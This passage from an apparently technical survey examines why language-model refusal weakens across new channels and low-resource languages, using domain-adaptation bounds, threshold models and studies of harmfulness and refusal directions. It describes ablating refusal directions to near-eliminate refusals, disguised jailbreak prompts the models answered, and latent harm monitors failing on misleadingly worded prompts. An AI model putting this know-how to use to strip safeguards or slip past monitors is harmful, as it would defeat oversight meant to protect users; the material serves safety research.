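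The same arithmetic limits how low the upper bound can go. A perfect model refuses 50% of the source prompts (the safety data) and 1% of the target prompts (the traffic). If H contains both that model and the rule "never refuse", the two disagree on those same percentages of prompts, so half the divergence is at least 49%. The upper bound is therefore at least 49% even for a model that never makes an error. A tester with a labeled test set can avoid this by matching its share of harmful prompts to the source's, but can't do so with unlabeled logs, where that share is unknown.

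If the share of harmful requests differs between speech and text, representations that match both overall and within each class carry no information about whether a request is harmful, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), another paper on fairness, proves. Matching within each class means that harmful spoken requests look like harmful written ones, and likewise for harmless requests. Suppose half the requests are harmful in one form and 1% in the other, and let a(z) and b(z) be the probabilities of a representation z among harmful and harmless requests. Matching overall then requires 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.01a + 0.99b, which simplifies to a = b, so harmful and harmless requests look the same.

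Experiments with adversarial training, one way to match representations, fit the theory. In this method, one network is trained to tell the two distributions apart, and another is trained to produce features that prevent it from doing so. Zhao and Gordon used it on US census records in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. As they gave matching more weight in training, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the combined error rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. Zhao and colleagues used adversarial training for digit classifiers across image collections with different mixes of digits. Target accuracy rose for the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

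These results don't show that an ordinary chat model has the problem, because the lower bounds apply only to the extent that its representations match. They matter more for training that deliberately narrows the gap between images and text. Matching can fail even when the class shares are equal, as in the four-point example, where both lower bounds are zero but the combined error is 100%. According to *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020), learned representations in practice usually show changes in both the class shares and what each class looks like.

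### What matching can discard

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* how a model could end up with something like the four-point example. Suppose that harmful requests are blunt and harmless ones are polite in the English safety data, while the reverse is true in speech. A representation that keeps only the tone, with 1 for blunt and 0 for polite, gives exactly the table at the start of this section. A representation that keeps only whether the request is harmful also has the same distribution in both channels, and it works perfectly in each.

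Both representations allow perfect refusal in English and have zero divergence. Labeled English prompts and unlabeled recordings don't distinguish between them, so a training method that minimizes source error and divergence could learn either one. If it learned the first, the model would fail on every spoken request.

Covariate shift holds for the full requests in this example, because a blunt harmful request is harmful in any channel. It fails for the representation that keeps only tone, because that representation merges blunt harmful requests with blunt harmless ones. The correct answer for "blunt" then depends on which kind is more common, which differs between the channels.

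Johansson and colleagues also prove that restricting a classifier to a fixed representation can lower the divergence but never raise it, and can raise λ but never lower it. If the divergence between English and Swahili is lower at one layer than in the raw text, that layer may capture their shared meaning, or it may have lost details that refusal needs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that the identity of the domain, such as the language or channel of an input, may carry information about the label. For example, a string of letters could be an ordinary word in one language and a slur in another. If training has removed the language from the representation, a model relying on that representation can't classify both uses correctly.

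Matching sometimes helps. One benchmark tests transfer from plain handwritten digits to digits laid over color photographs. Earlier studies reached more than 55% accuracy on it by training on the plain digits alone, and more than 80% by also using unlabeled photographs. As Johansson and colleagues removed digits from the target, the advantage of matching shrank and eventually disappeared. When source and target were both plain digits, so that the source already covered the target, matching made the classifier steadily worse as they removed more digits.

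### What overlapping support adds

The support of a distribution is the region where it puts probability. If the source's support covers the target's, the two distributions don't have to match, because every kind of target input also occurs in the source and a tester can correct for how often. Let w(z) be the probability of representation z in the target divided by its probability in the source. Then:

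ε_T(h) = average over source prompts of w(z) × [1 if h is wrong, 0 if it is right]

This equation is exact as long as the correct answer for a given representation is the same in the safety data and in traffic. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts occupy separate regions, and that each class has the same distribution of representations in both datasets. If 50% of the safety data and 1% of traffic are harmful, each harmful prompt in the safety data gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each harmless one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the model is wrong on 2% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones, its error is 3% on the safety data and, after weighting, about 4% on traffic. Forcing the two datasets to have the same overall distribution of representations would give a combined error of at least 49%.

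Johansson and colleagues prove a bound that applies even when the source covers only part of the target. The target error is at most the weighted source error, plus a penalty for target probability in regions where the source has too little, plus a term for information that the representation loses. A tester can estimate the first two without target labels, but not the third. If the source and target supports do not overlap, the penalty reaches its maximum and the bound is useless. Raw text and raw audio have no overlap, so any overlap has to come from the model's representations. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) applies a similar idea to training. It uses a relaxed form of matching that is enough for good target performance under stated assumptions.

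Weighting can also greatly increase error if its assumptions are wrong. Ben-David, Luu and their coauthors describe two tasks that a learner can't tell apart without target labels. In the first, ordinary training gives 100% error on the target, and weighting reduces it to nearly zero. In the second, where covariate shift doesn't hold, ordinary training makes almost no errors, and weighting raises the error to nearly 100%.

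Even when the source and target overlap well, learning can require an enormous number of examples. Redko and colleagues describe a result by Ben-David and Urner (2012) for a very easy case in which the divergence is zero, covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, and the target prompts are either all harmful or all harmless. With N possible inputs, a learner still needs at least √(0.6N) examples to get an error below 10% with 90% confidence, or about 775,000 for a trillion possible inputs. It needs so many because the label of one input gives no information about the labels of nearby inputs. If nearby inputs usually have the same label, labeled source examples alone can be enough, but the number guaranteed to suffice grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is practical for a single harmfulness score but not for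 4,096 activations.

### Sufficient conditions and what a tester can check

Several sets of conditions do guarantee transfer. The first is small source error, small divergence and small λ. Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a term that is easier to interpret:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

Here d is the largest difference between how often any two rules in H disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target, and f_S and f_T give the correct answers in each distribution. The proof treats f_S and f_T as rules in H, so H must contain both. The last term measures how often the same representation has different correct answers in the two distributions, which is 100% in the four-point example.

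The most recent conditions allow the distributions to differ. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) learn a representation from labeled source data, estimate the weights w(z) in that representation, and then fit a weighted classifier. They require the source to cover the target and the representation to be *sufficient*, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. A sufficient representation can discard other information, such as a speaker's accent. Their analysis also includes the error that remains when a learned representation isn't sufficient.

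| Guarantee | Can be checked without target labels | Needs target labels |
|---|---|---|
| The original bound | Source error, divergence | λ |
| The bound with f_S and f_T | Source error, divergence | Whether the same representation calls for the same answer |
| Weighting | Coverage and weights, given enough data | Whether the representation is sufficient on the target |
| Overlap with similar labels for nearby inputs | Coverage | Whether nearby target inputs share a label |

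An outsider testing a commercial model that hides its activations can measure the source error and compare raw inputs, which are easy to tell apart in any two channels. The developer, or anyone with an open model, can also estimate divergence and coverage at each layer. These checks can show that a guarantee doesn't apply, for example when a domain classifier separates speech from text almost perfectly at every layer. They can't confirm that a guarantee applies, because every row of the table includes a condition that depends on which target requests are harmful.

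## Kinds of distribution shift and how each affects refusal

The size of the divergence is not enough to predict whether refusal transfers, so it helps to ask what kind of change a new channel brings. The standard classification of shifts is useful for this, although the same channel can belong to one class based on its inputs and another based on the model's activations.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

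Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, start from the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y. There are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

For refusal, y is "harmful" or "harmless". Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
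|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) | p(y given x) | Users write in Swahili instead of English |
| Label | p(y) | p(x given y) | Half the safety data is harmful, but only 1% of traffic |
| Conditional | p(y given x) | p(x) | A chatbot for children must now decline questions about cocktails |

Kouw and Loog call label shift "prior shift" and conditional shift "concept shift". Their example of conditional shift is a medical prognosis in which doctors begin to count more outcomes as complications.

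Label shift is the mildest kind of shift for refusal, because the model still refuses the same share of harmful requests and the same share of harmless ones. But it can greatly change the share of refusals that are mistakes. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 4.3% of harmless ones, 4.6% of its refusals are mistakes on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 83% are mistakes when only 1% of requests are harmful.

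According to Kouw and Loog, a learner can adapt to covariate or label shift without labeled target data, but not to conditional shift. A new language or encoding seems to be one of the first two kinds.

### How covariate shift becomes conditional shift inside a model

Let t(x) be the translation, recording or encoding of a request x. If t is faithful, it changes the form of the request but not what the person is asking for, so the correct answer f stays the same:

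f(t(x)) = f(x)

This is covariate shift in the input. But the model's decision depends on its representation of the request, g(x). For a given representation z, the chance that the request is harmful is:

P(harmful | z) = P(harmful and g(x) = z) / P(g(x) = z)

Suppose that people make the same requests equally often in English and Swahili.

1. If g(t(x)) = g(x) for every request, the Swahili requests with representation z are exact translations of the English requests with representation z. Both probabilities in the fraction are the same in the two languages, so the model's representations don't shift at all.
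2. If g(t(x)) differs from g(x), the Swahili requests with representation z may be translations of other English requests, with other correct answers. The fraction can then change, which is conditional shift.

For example, a model that misreads one Swahili verb might represent the Swahili for "How do I forge my doctor's signature?" the way it represents the English "How do I read my doctor's signature?" The model should then answer when that representation comes from the English prompt and refuse when it comes from the Swahili one. The correct response to each question is the same in both languages, so the conditional shift comes entirely from how the model maps Swahili text to representations.

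A tester who assumes covariate shift in the input may therefore still need labeled target prompts. But a representation can move a long way without harming refusal, so we need a model of which movements harm it.

### A threshold model of refusal

Suppose a model refuses whenever the harmfulness score exceeds a threshold τ. Signal detection theory describes such decisions with two numbers, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, defines in general terms. Here, sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. The criterion is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between those averages.

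Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimate both from refusal rates. With H for the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and F for the share of harmless ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. The formulas assume both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread.

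Suppose harmless English prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ = 3. With τ = 1.72, the model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 4.3% of the harmless ones, and the criterion is 0.22. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one averages 3, with a standard deviation of √2, and is positive 98% of the time, so the AUC is 0.98.

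Four changes show what can happen on a new channel if the threshold stays at 1.72:

| Change | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English) | 0 | 3 | 90% | 4.3% | 0.98 |
| Sideways movement | 0 | 3 | 90% | 4.3% | 0.98 |
| Downward slide | −1.53 | 1.47 | 40% | 0.06% | 0.98 |
| Overlap | 1 | 2 | 61% | 24% | 0.76 |
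| Broken link | 0 | 3 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.98 |

### Sideways movement

A representation can move at right angles to the refusal direction without changing its score. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and harmful prompt A had activations (5, 5), which gave a score of 7.0. Suppose speech adds (−8, 6) to every representation. Prompt A moves to (−3, 11), and its score is still 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 11 = 7.0. The other three prompts' scores don't change either.

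The first activation is now negative for every spoken prompt and positive for every written one, so a domain classifier separates the channels perfectly. The divergence reaches its maximum if H contains all linear rules on the activations, which makes the bound useless, but it is zero if H contains only cutoffs on the score. In that case, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and the normal distributions above, the source error is 7.1% and λ is 13.4%, so the bound is 20.5%. The model's actual error on the new channel is 7.1%.

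The class of rules used to measure distribution shift should be as close as possible to the rule the model actually follows when it refuses, because any larger class also counts shifts that don't affect refusal.

### Downward slide

Now suppose every score falls by 1.53. The two classes are still three standard deviations apart, and the AUC is still 0.98, but the threshold is now too high. The model refuses only 40% of harmful prompts. It also refuses almost no harmless ones, so a tester who looked only at over-refusal would think the model had improved.

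Covariate shift in the input has become conditional shift in the score. If half the prompts are harmful, an English prompt with a score of 0.7 has an 8% chance of being harmful, while a prompt with the same score on the new channel has a 90% chance. No single cutoff works well on both channels, so λ rises to 24%. Half the divergence is 28%, which brings the bound to about 60%, while the actual error is 30%.

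Lowering the threshold by 1.53 on the new channel, or adding 1.53 along the refusal direction to every representation there, restores both refusal rates exactly. Aziz and colleagues attribute the weaker refusal in low-resource languages mainly to this kind of miscalibration.

Finding the right correction requires some labeled target prompts, because label shift, here a change in the share of harmful prompts, can also lower the average score. English prompts average 1.5 when half of them are harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the average would be 0.03 even with no slide in the scores. A tester who mistook this drop for a slide and lowered the threshold by 1.47 would make the model refuse 40% of harmless requests.

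A developer could also try to move the threshold with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied these instructions in 13 models while keeping the requests fixed. The criterion averaged 0.55 with instructions to answer directly and 0.30 with instructions to refuse unsafe requests, and it was lower with the refusal instructions in every model. The effects on d′ were less consistent. The results are less certain for three proprietary models, which answered only about 30 requests under each set of instructions.

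The difference of 0.25 is about a sixth of the slide in our example. If instructions had the same effect on the new channel, they would raise the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 40% to 50%, but most of the gap would remain.

Small samples can also make a shift in the refusal threshold look like a loss of discrimination. A model that refuses 0.06% of harmless prompts will probably refuse none in a sample of 200. Since z(0%) is infinite, testers commonly add half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. With 200 prompts in each class, this correction gives an estimated d′ of about 2.6 when the true value is 3.

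### Overlap

If the classes move toward each other until they are one standard deviation apart, the AUC falls to 0.76. A new threshold can't fix this, because restoring refusal of harmful prompts to 90% would mean also refusing 61% of harmless ones, and keeping over-refusal at 4.3% would mean letting through 76% of harmful ones. The threshold with the lowest error on balanced data misclassifies 31% of each class. Adding the lowest possible source error of 6.7% gives a λ of 38%.

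The tester's choice of harmless prompts can affect whether a channel shows a slide or overlap. A question about how banks detect forged signatures is harder to tell from a request to forge one than a request for a cake recipe is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced easy harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests. On a Qwen model, the average AUC fell by 0.003 in English but by 0.276 in low-resource languages. That larger drop would take an AUC of 0.98 to about 0.70, lower than in our example of overlap. The paper therefore disputes that the representation in these languages is intact and argues that resetting the threshold can recover refusals even from a weak remaining signal.

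A low AUC along the English refusal direction doesn't prove that the information is gone, since another direction might still separate the classes. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, give an extreme example involving a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and Falcon-Mamba, which processes text by updating a running state. They used pairs of activations for the same prompts to fit a rotation from one model's space to the other's. A classifier trained to detect harm in the transformer then separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba with an AUC of 1.00. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the AUC was 0.33.

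The same could happen with two channels in one model. The English direction would then separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in the new channel, even though a rotated direction would separate them easily. A tester should therefore fit a new direction to labeled prompts from the target channel before concluding that the model has lost the distinction. But even if the new direction separates them, the model won't necessarily refuse the harmful ones.

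### Broken link

The threshold model uses a single score both to recognize harm and to decide whether to refuse, but a real model may use separate signals. In the last row of the table, harmful requests still get high harmfulness scores, but a separate refusal signal no longer responds to them. The model then refuses 4.3% of harmful requests and 4.3% of harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, provide the main evidence that the signals are distinct. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with fixed markers after the instruction. At each position they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model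 answered and the harmless ones that it refused.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the full prompt, they were closer to harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. The first position therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second reflected whether the model would refuse it.

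Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made models refuse them, so neither this result nor the clusters alone show that the two signals have different effects. To test for a difference, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked the models whether each request could cause harm, instead of asking them to carry it out. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. In Llama 2, the researchers measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

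The separation also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and close to a right angle in late layers, and they found a similar structure in five model families. They then compared three kinds of disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered:

- Role-play prompts had a strong harmfulness signal but a weak refusal signal, as in a broken link.
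- Prompts hidden in computer code had weak signals of both kinds and landed near harmless ones.
- Reworded prompts had a weak harmfulness signal and a strong refusal signal, yet the model still answered.

A single-threshold model doesn't explain the results for the reworded prompts, because their high refusal signal should have led to refusal. A score from one layer and token evidently leaves out part of what determines the reply.

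One possible fix is a separate monitor that acts on the harmfulness signal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. On persuasive harmful prompts given to Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, while Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, was 17.8% accurate.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested the idea on 15 models. It examined prompts that one model refused and another answered, and confirmed that the signals are largely separate. Its statistic is 0 if the models' scores reflect only the prompt, and positive if each score follows its own model's decision. The statistic was 0.04 at the end of the instruction, 0.23 at the end of the full prompt, and 0.45 for a direct measure of each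 model's tendency to begin with a refusal.

But the harmfulness signal was weaker on prompts with misleading wording. On familiar kinds of prompts, every monitor that read activations had an AUC of at least 0.998. When Mishra and colleagues used prompts whose wording made harmful requests look innocent or harmless ones look alarming, Latent Guard's median AUC fell to 0.62. In the threshold model, this AUC means the classes are only 0.43 standard deviations apart. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.75, and Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard in every model. These prompts were all text, so a model may fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones even without a change of channel.

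Mishra and colleagues set Latent Guard to allow as many false alarms as the models' own refusals produced. It then caught 23% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. Applied at the end of the full prompt, the method caught 44%, but there it mostly detected the model's own decision. Part of the improvement also came from counting refusals by searching replies for typical phrases. An outside check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help.

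Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link with a fine-tuning method that trains a model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. The method does the same while the model writes its reply. It cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and it also reduced over-refusal. The method still needs a harmfulness signal at some point in the prompt or reply, so it can't help when the model never recognizes the harm.

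A readable signal may also have no effect on refusal. Falcon-Mamba computes a "step size" that controls how much each token changes its running state. Bosco and Srinivasan used the step size to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.95, even though the prompts were worded so similarly that a classifier using only surface features reached 0.54. But holding the step size constant left refusal unchanged. Audio models show a similar difference between directions that can be read and directions that affect refusal.

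### Several directions for refusal

Sideways movement, at right angles to the usual refusal direction, is harmless only if refusal depends on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested. A cone is the set of directions produced by adding a few basis directions with non-negative weights. Sideways movement could therefore still move a representation along another direction that affects refusal, so a tester who finds the score unchanged on a new channel should still measure refusal rates.

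Ablation also suggests that refusal has more than one component. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety refusals, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed all of them.

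A model may decline a spoken or encoded request because it can't make out what the person wants. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts that they wrote. Each set had a request about something the model couldn't know, an unsafe request, and an acceptable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

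A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their acceptable versions also separated unanswerable requests from theirs, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and that later layers supply the reason.

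A score learned from safety refusals may rise for a harmless request that the model can't answer. If both scores and refusals are high on encoded text, the model may be recognizing harm, or it may be failing to read the code. Adding harmless encoded prompts to the test helps separate these explanations, since a model that can't read the code should also decline many of those or give garbled answers.

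### Telling the cases apart

A tester who sees only a model's replies can estimate d′ and the criterion from refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. With a large enough sample, these estimates can distinguish a slide from overlap. But a broken link also lowers the d′ calculated from replies, so distinguishing it from overlap requires the activations. Another test is to add directions to the activations. After a slide, adding the harmfulness direction should restore refusal. With a broken link, adding that direction should have little effect, while adding the refusal direction should still make the model refuse.

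| Case | Observable sign | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | A domain classifier separates the channels, but scores and refusal rates stay the same for each class | None needed |
| Downward slide | The model refuses fewer harmful and fewer harmless prompts, while the AUC stays the same | Lower the threshold on this channel, or add a fixed amount along the refusal direction, using labeled prompts to choose the amount |
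| Overlap | The AUC falls, perhaps only when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones | Look for a better direction using labeled target prompts, and train the model on the channel if there is none |
| Broken link | The AUC of the harmfulness score stays high, but refusal no longer depends on it | Fine-tune the model to connect the two signals, or use a separate monitor after testing it on reworded prompts |

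## Languages: where refusal weakens and what remains inside the model

Translation is the easiest change of channel to study because a request and its translation normally have the same correct answer. Researchers agree that refusal weakens in some languages but disagree about whether models fail to detect harmful requests in those languages or detect them and answer anyway.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

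Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. They started with PolyRefuse, a set of English prompts that Wang and colleagues had translated with Google Translate, and added nine languages. They classed ten languages as high-resource (above 1% of Common Crawl), seven as medium-resource (0.1% to 1%), and six as low-resource (below 0.1%). The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

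On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table lists the refusal rate for harmful prompts first, then the rate for harmless ones.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
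| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |

Most of the decline comes between the medium and low tiers, and Gemma hardly changes before then. The worst case was Qwen in Amharic. It refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there didn't depend on whether a prompt was harmful.

The models didn't refuse the other 56.1% of low-resource prompts, but that figure is closer to a ceiling on harmful compliance than an estimate of it. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies, was told to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals.

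The measured refusal rate can also depend on the judge. For Llama's replies in Korean, it was 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 57.5% and 95.6% with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Llama's apparent weakness in Korean, and a similar one in Japanese, may therefore be mostly measurement error. The collapse in low-resource languages is better established, since GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3Guard gave similar results in the four that Qwen3Guard covers. Their average refusal rates for harmful prompts in those languages differed by at most 4 points for every model.

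### What the activations still show

Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the pooled activations of the ten high-resource languages. Ablating it at a middle layer reduced refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. They then scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and well above chance in all of them, including some where the model rarely refused.

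In the threshold model, an AUC of 0.85 puts harmful and harmless prompts only about 1.5 standard deviations apart, half the distance in the earlier English example. Refusing 90% of harmful prompts would then mean refusing 42% of harmless ones. With an AUC of 0.95, it would mean refusing 15%. Languages with an AUC "above 0.85" therefore include some where a new threshold would almost restore refusal and others where it would not. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests from an instruction dataset, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. As described earlier, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones reduce the AUC far more in low-resource languages than in English.

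In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower harmfulness scores, which fits the downward shift in the threshold model. Adding the direction also restored many refusals. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones, and even then the models did not refuse some prompts.

### Resetting the threshold with a few labels

A shift like this should also be easy to correct. For each low-resource language, Aziz and colleagues took a few harmful and harmless examples, chose the cutoff that best separated them, and tested it on new prompts. A cutoff from the high-resource languages could fit badly, especially in Qwen and Llama, but one or two examples per class from the target language often improved it. Using the same few examples to compute a new direction usually worked less well, which makes sense because that requires estimating thousands of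 numbers instead of one.

Labels therefore matter in practice as well as in the bound, but choosing a cutoff may take very few labels, and they may not have to come from the target language. When the researchers calibrated a classifier on one low-resource language and used it on another, its average F1 score was lower than when the two languages were the same. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The score fell from 0.912 to 0.908 for Gemma, from 0.843 to 0.792 for Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 for Llama. Neither language family nor script explained which pairs worked.

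The researchers used a classifier to control whether the model refused. The classifier used ten directions derived from the high-resource languages, plus 32 labeled examples per class from the target language. The researchers added the shared direction to the model's activations when the classifier labeled a prompt harmful, and ablated that direction when it labeled the prompt harmless. The last column below shows what share of the gap between low- and high-resource languages this closed.

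| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 30% |

Without any target labels, the same method made Llama worse, and its refusal of harmful prompts fell from 32.5% to 24.3%.

The models still failed to refuse some harmful prompts, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94% of these prompts harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labeled 68% of them harmful, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. Qwen in Amharic was again the extreme case. The classifier identified 83.6% of all harmful prompts, but the model left 52.1% of all harmful prompts unrefused even with the direction added.

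### How far one refusal direction reaches

Wang and colleagues had earlier offered a different explanation, based on the same three models and 14 of the same languages. They computed refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai and found that these had nearly the same effect as the English one. Ablating any of them raised the models' non-refusal rate on harmful prompts in the other languages to around 90% or more. The directions were also nearly parallel.

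These models failed to refuse between 57% and 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attributed this to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In plots of the activations, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters in English but were closer together in other languages, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the clusters. A missing direction can't explain the failures if the direction is the same in every language.

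They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the other class. It can range from −1 to 1, and higher values mean cleaner clusters. Each cell below gives the silhouette score, followed by the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
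| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 / 1.9% | 0.22 / 3.5% | 0.23 / 11.9% | 0.24 / 10.0% | 0.32 / 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 / 9.6% | 0.24 / 13.5% | 0.20 / 14.9% | 0.21 / 21.0% | 0.29 / 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 / 0.4% | 0.29 / 1.4% | 0.28 / 3.1% | 0.28 / 4.5% | 0.23 / 56.6% |

Gemma's results fit the explanation, since refusal gets worse in the same order as separation. The results for the other two models contradict it. Llama separates the classes better in Yoruba than in German, yet it fails to refuse 83% of the Yoruba prompts and 3.5% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the classes are close together. If so, the score is a poor way to find the languages where refusal fails.

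Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in their set, as Ivanova (2026) pointed out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The last two columns show the results of adding or ablating the English direction.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts not refused | After addition | After ablation |
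|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% | 99.8% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | – | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% | 99.1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% | 97.7% |

The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, and ablating it raised non-refusal of English prompts from 4.9% to 93%. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised non-refusal of English prompts to only 6%.

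Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages with very weak refusal don't reliably affect any language. The second claim seems too strong for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised non-refusal from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The effects on Bashkir and Tajik themselves are much harder to judge, because the model already failed to refuse about 90% of those prompts, so ablation could raise non-refusal by only about 10 points.

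The weak Bashkir direction may also have a simpler explanation. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues' method discards harmful prompts that the model shows no sign of refusing. Because the model refuses only 12% of Bashkir prompts, few would be left to average, and the result could be noisy. The result also depends on the layer. At layer 30, which gave the best English direction, the Bashkir direction was at a right angle to the English one. But similarity to English was highest at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik, so a test at one layer can miss a signal that the model computes earlier or later.

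### How far the two explanations conflict

Aziz and colleagues say that the models can tell harmful from harmless prompts but don't act on the difference, while Wang and colleagues say that the models separate the two poorly. But both papers find that a direction from high-resource languages affects refusal in low-resource ones, and that adding it fixes some of the failures to refuse. Ivanova likewise found that adding the English direction turned about half of the non-refusals in Bashkir and Tajik into refusals.

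Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The AUC looks only at position along one direction, while the silhouette score uses distances in the whole space, including differences of topic, grammar and length. Suppose that activations vary equally in D dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the class averages are 3 apart along one of them. Two prompts from the same class are typically √(2D) apart, and two from different classes √(2D + 9), so:

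silhouette score ≈ 1 − √(2D / (2D + 9))

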